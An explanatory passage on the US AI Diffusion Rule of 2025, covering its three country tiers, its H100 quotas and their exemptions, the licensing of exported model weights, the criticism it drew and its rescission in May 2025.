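The closest any government has come to limiting chips by country is the AI Diffusion Rule, a unilateral US export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted other countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rest each got a default quota of about 50,000 H100s, which they could double by giving the United States security assurances.

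The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the quota as a limit on each country's "cumulative maximum installed base" through 2027. In practice it limited net additions over three years, because chips that arrived before January 2025 didn't count and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting.

Companies could get around the quota with small orders. Each company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the Bureau planned to measure each country's total by adding up its licences. Thirty companies buying the maximum could therefore import slightly more than the three-year quota in one year without using any of it.

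Large companies also had a legal way around a host country's quota. If the Bureau of Industry and Security approved a company's security, its chips no longer counted towards that quota, according to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. An approved foreign company instead got its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau set these allowances to lag about a year behind the size of the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so it was using the expected size of future training runs to decide how many chips a company could have.

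Approved companies from the United States and its allies could put up to 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the allied group. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could therefore put 350,000 in one such country, seven times the country's default quota. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The quotas were tightest for chips that approved companies did not control, so a country's total could be several times its quota.

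The rule also used the size of training runs directly. It would have required a licence to export the parameters of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Models less capable than the best published one would also have been exempt, whatever their training compute, because anyone who wanted such a model could download a better one.

The aim was partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep the world's AI "on American rails", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Countries with few chips faced quotas, while the United States, which had most of the world's chips, faced none. A treaty based on contribution to risk would do roughly the opposite, limiting mainly the countries with the most chips.

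The countries with quotas had the most to lose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, singled out Malaysia, which had been on course to rank third in the world for data centres by 2026, and also mentioned India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. It argued that the quotas would push such countries towards open models, many of them Chinese, and so weaken the American lead that the quotas were meant to protect.

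The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Because the quotas never took effect, there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.
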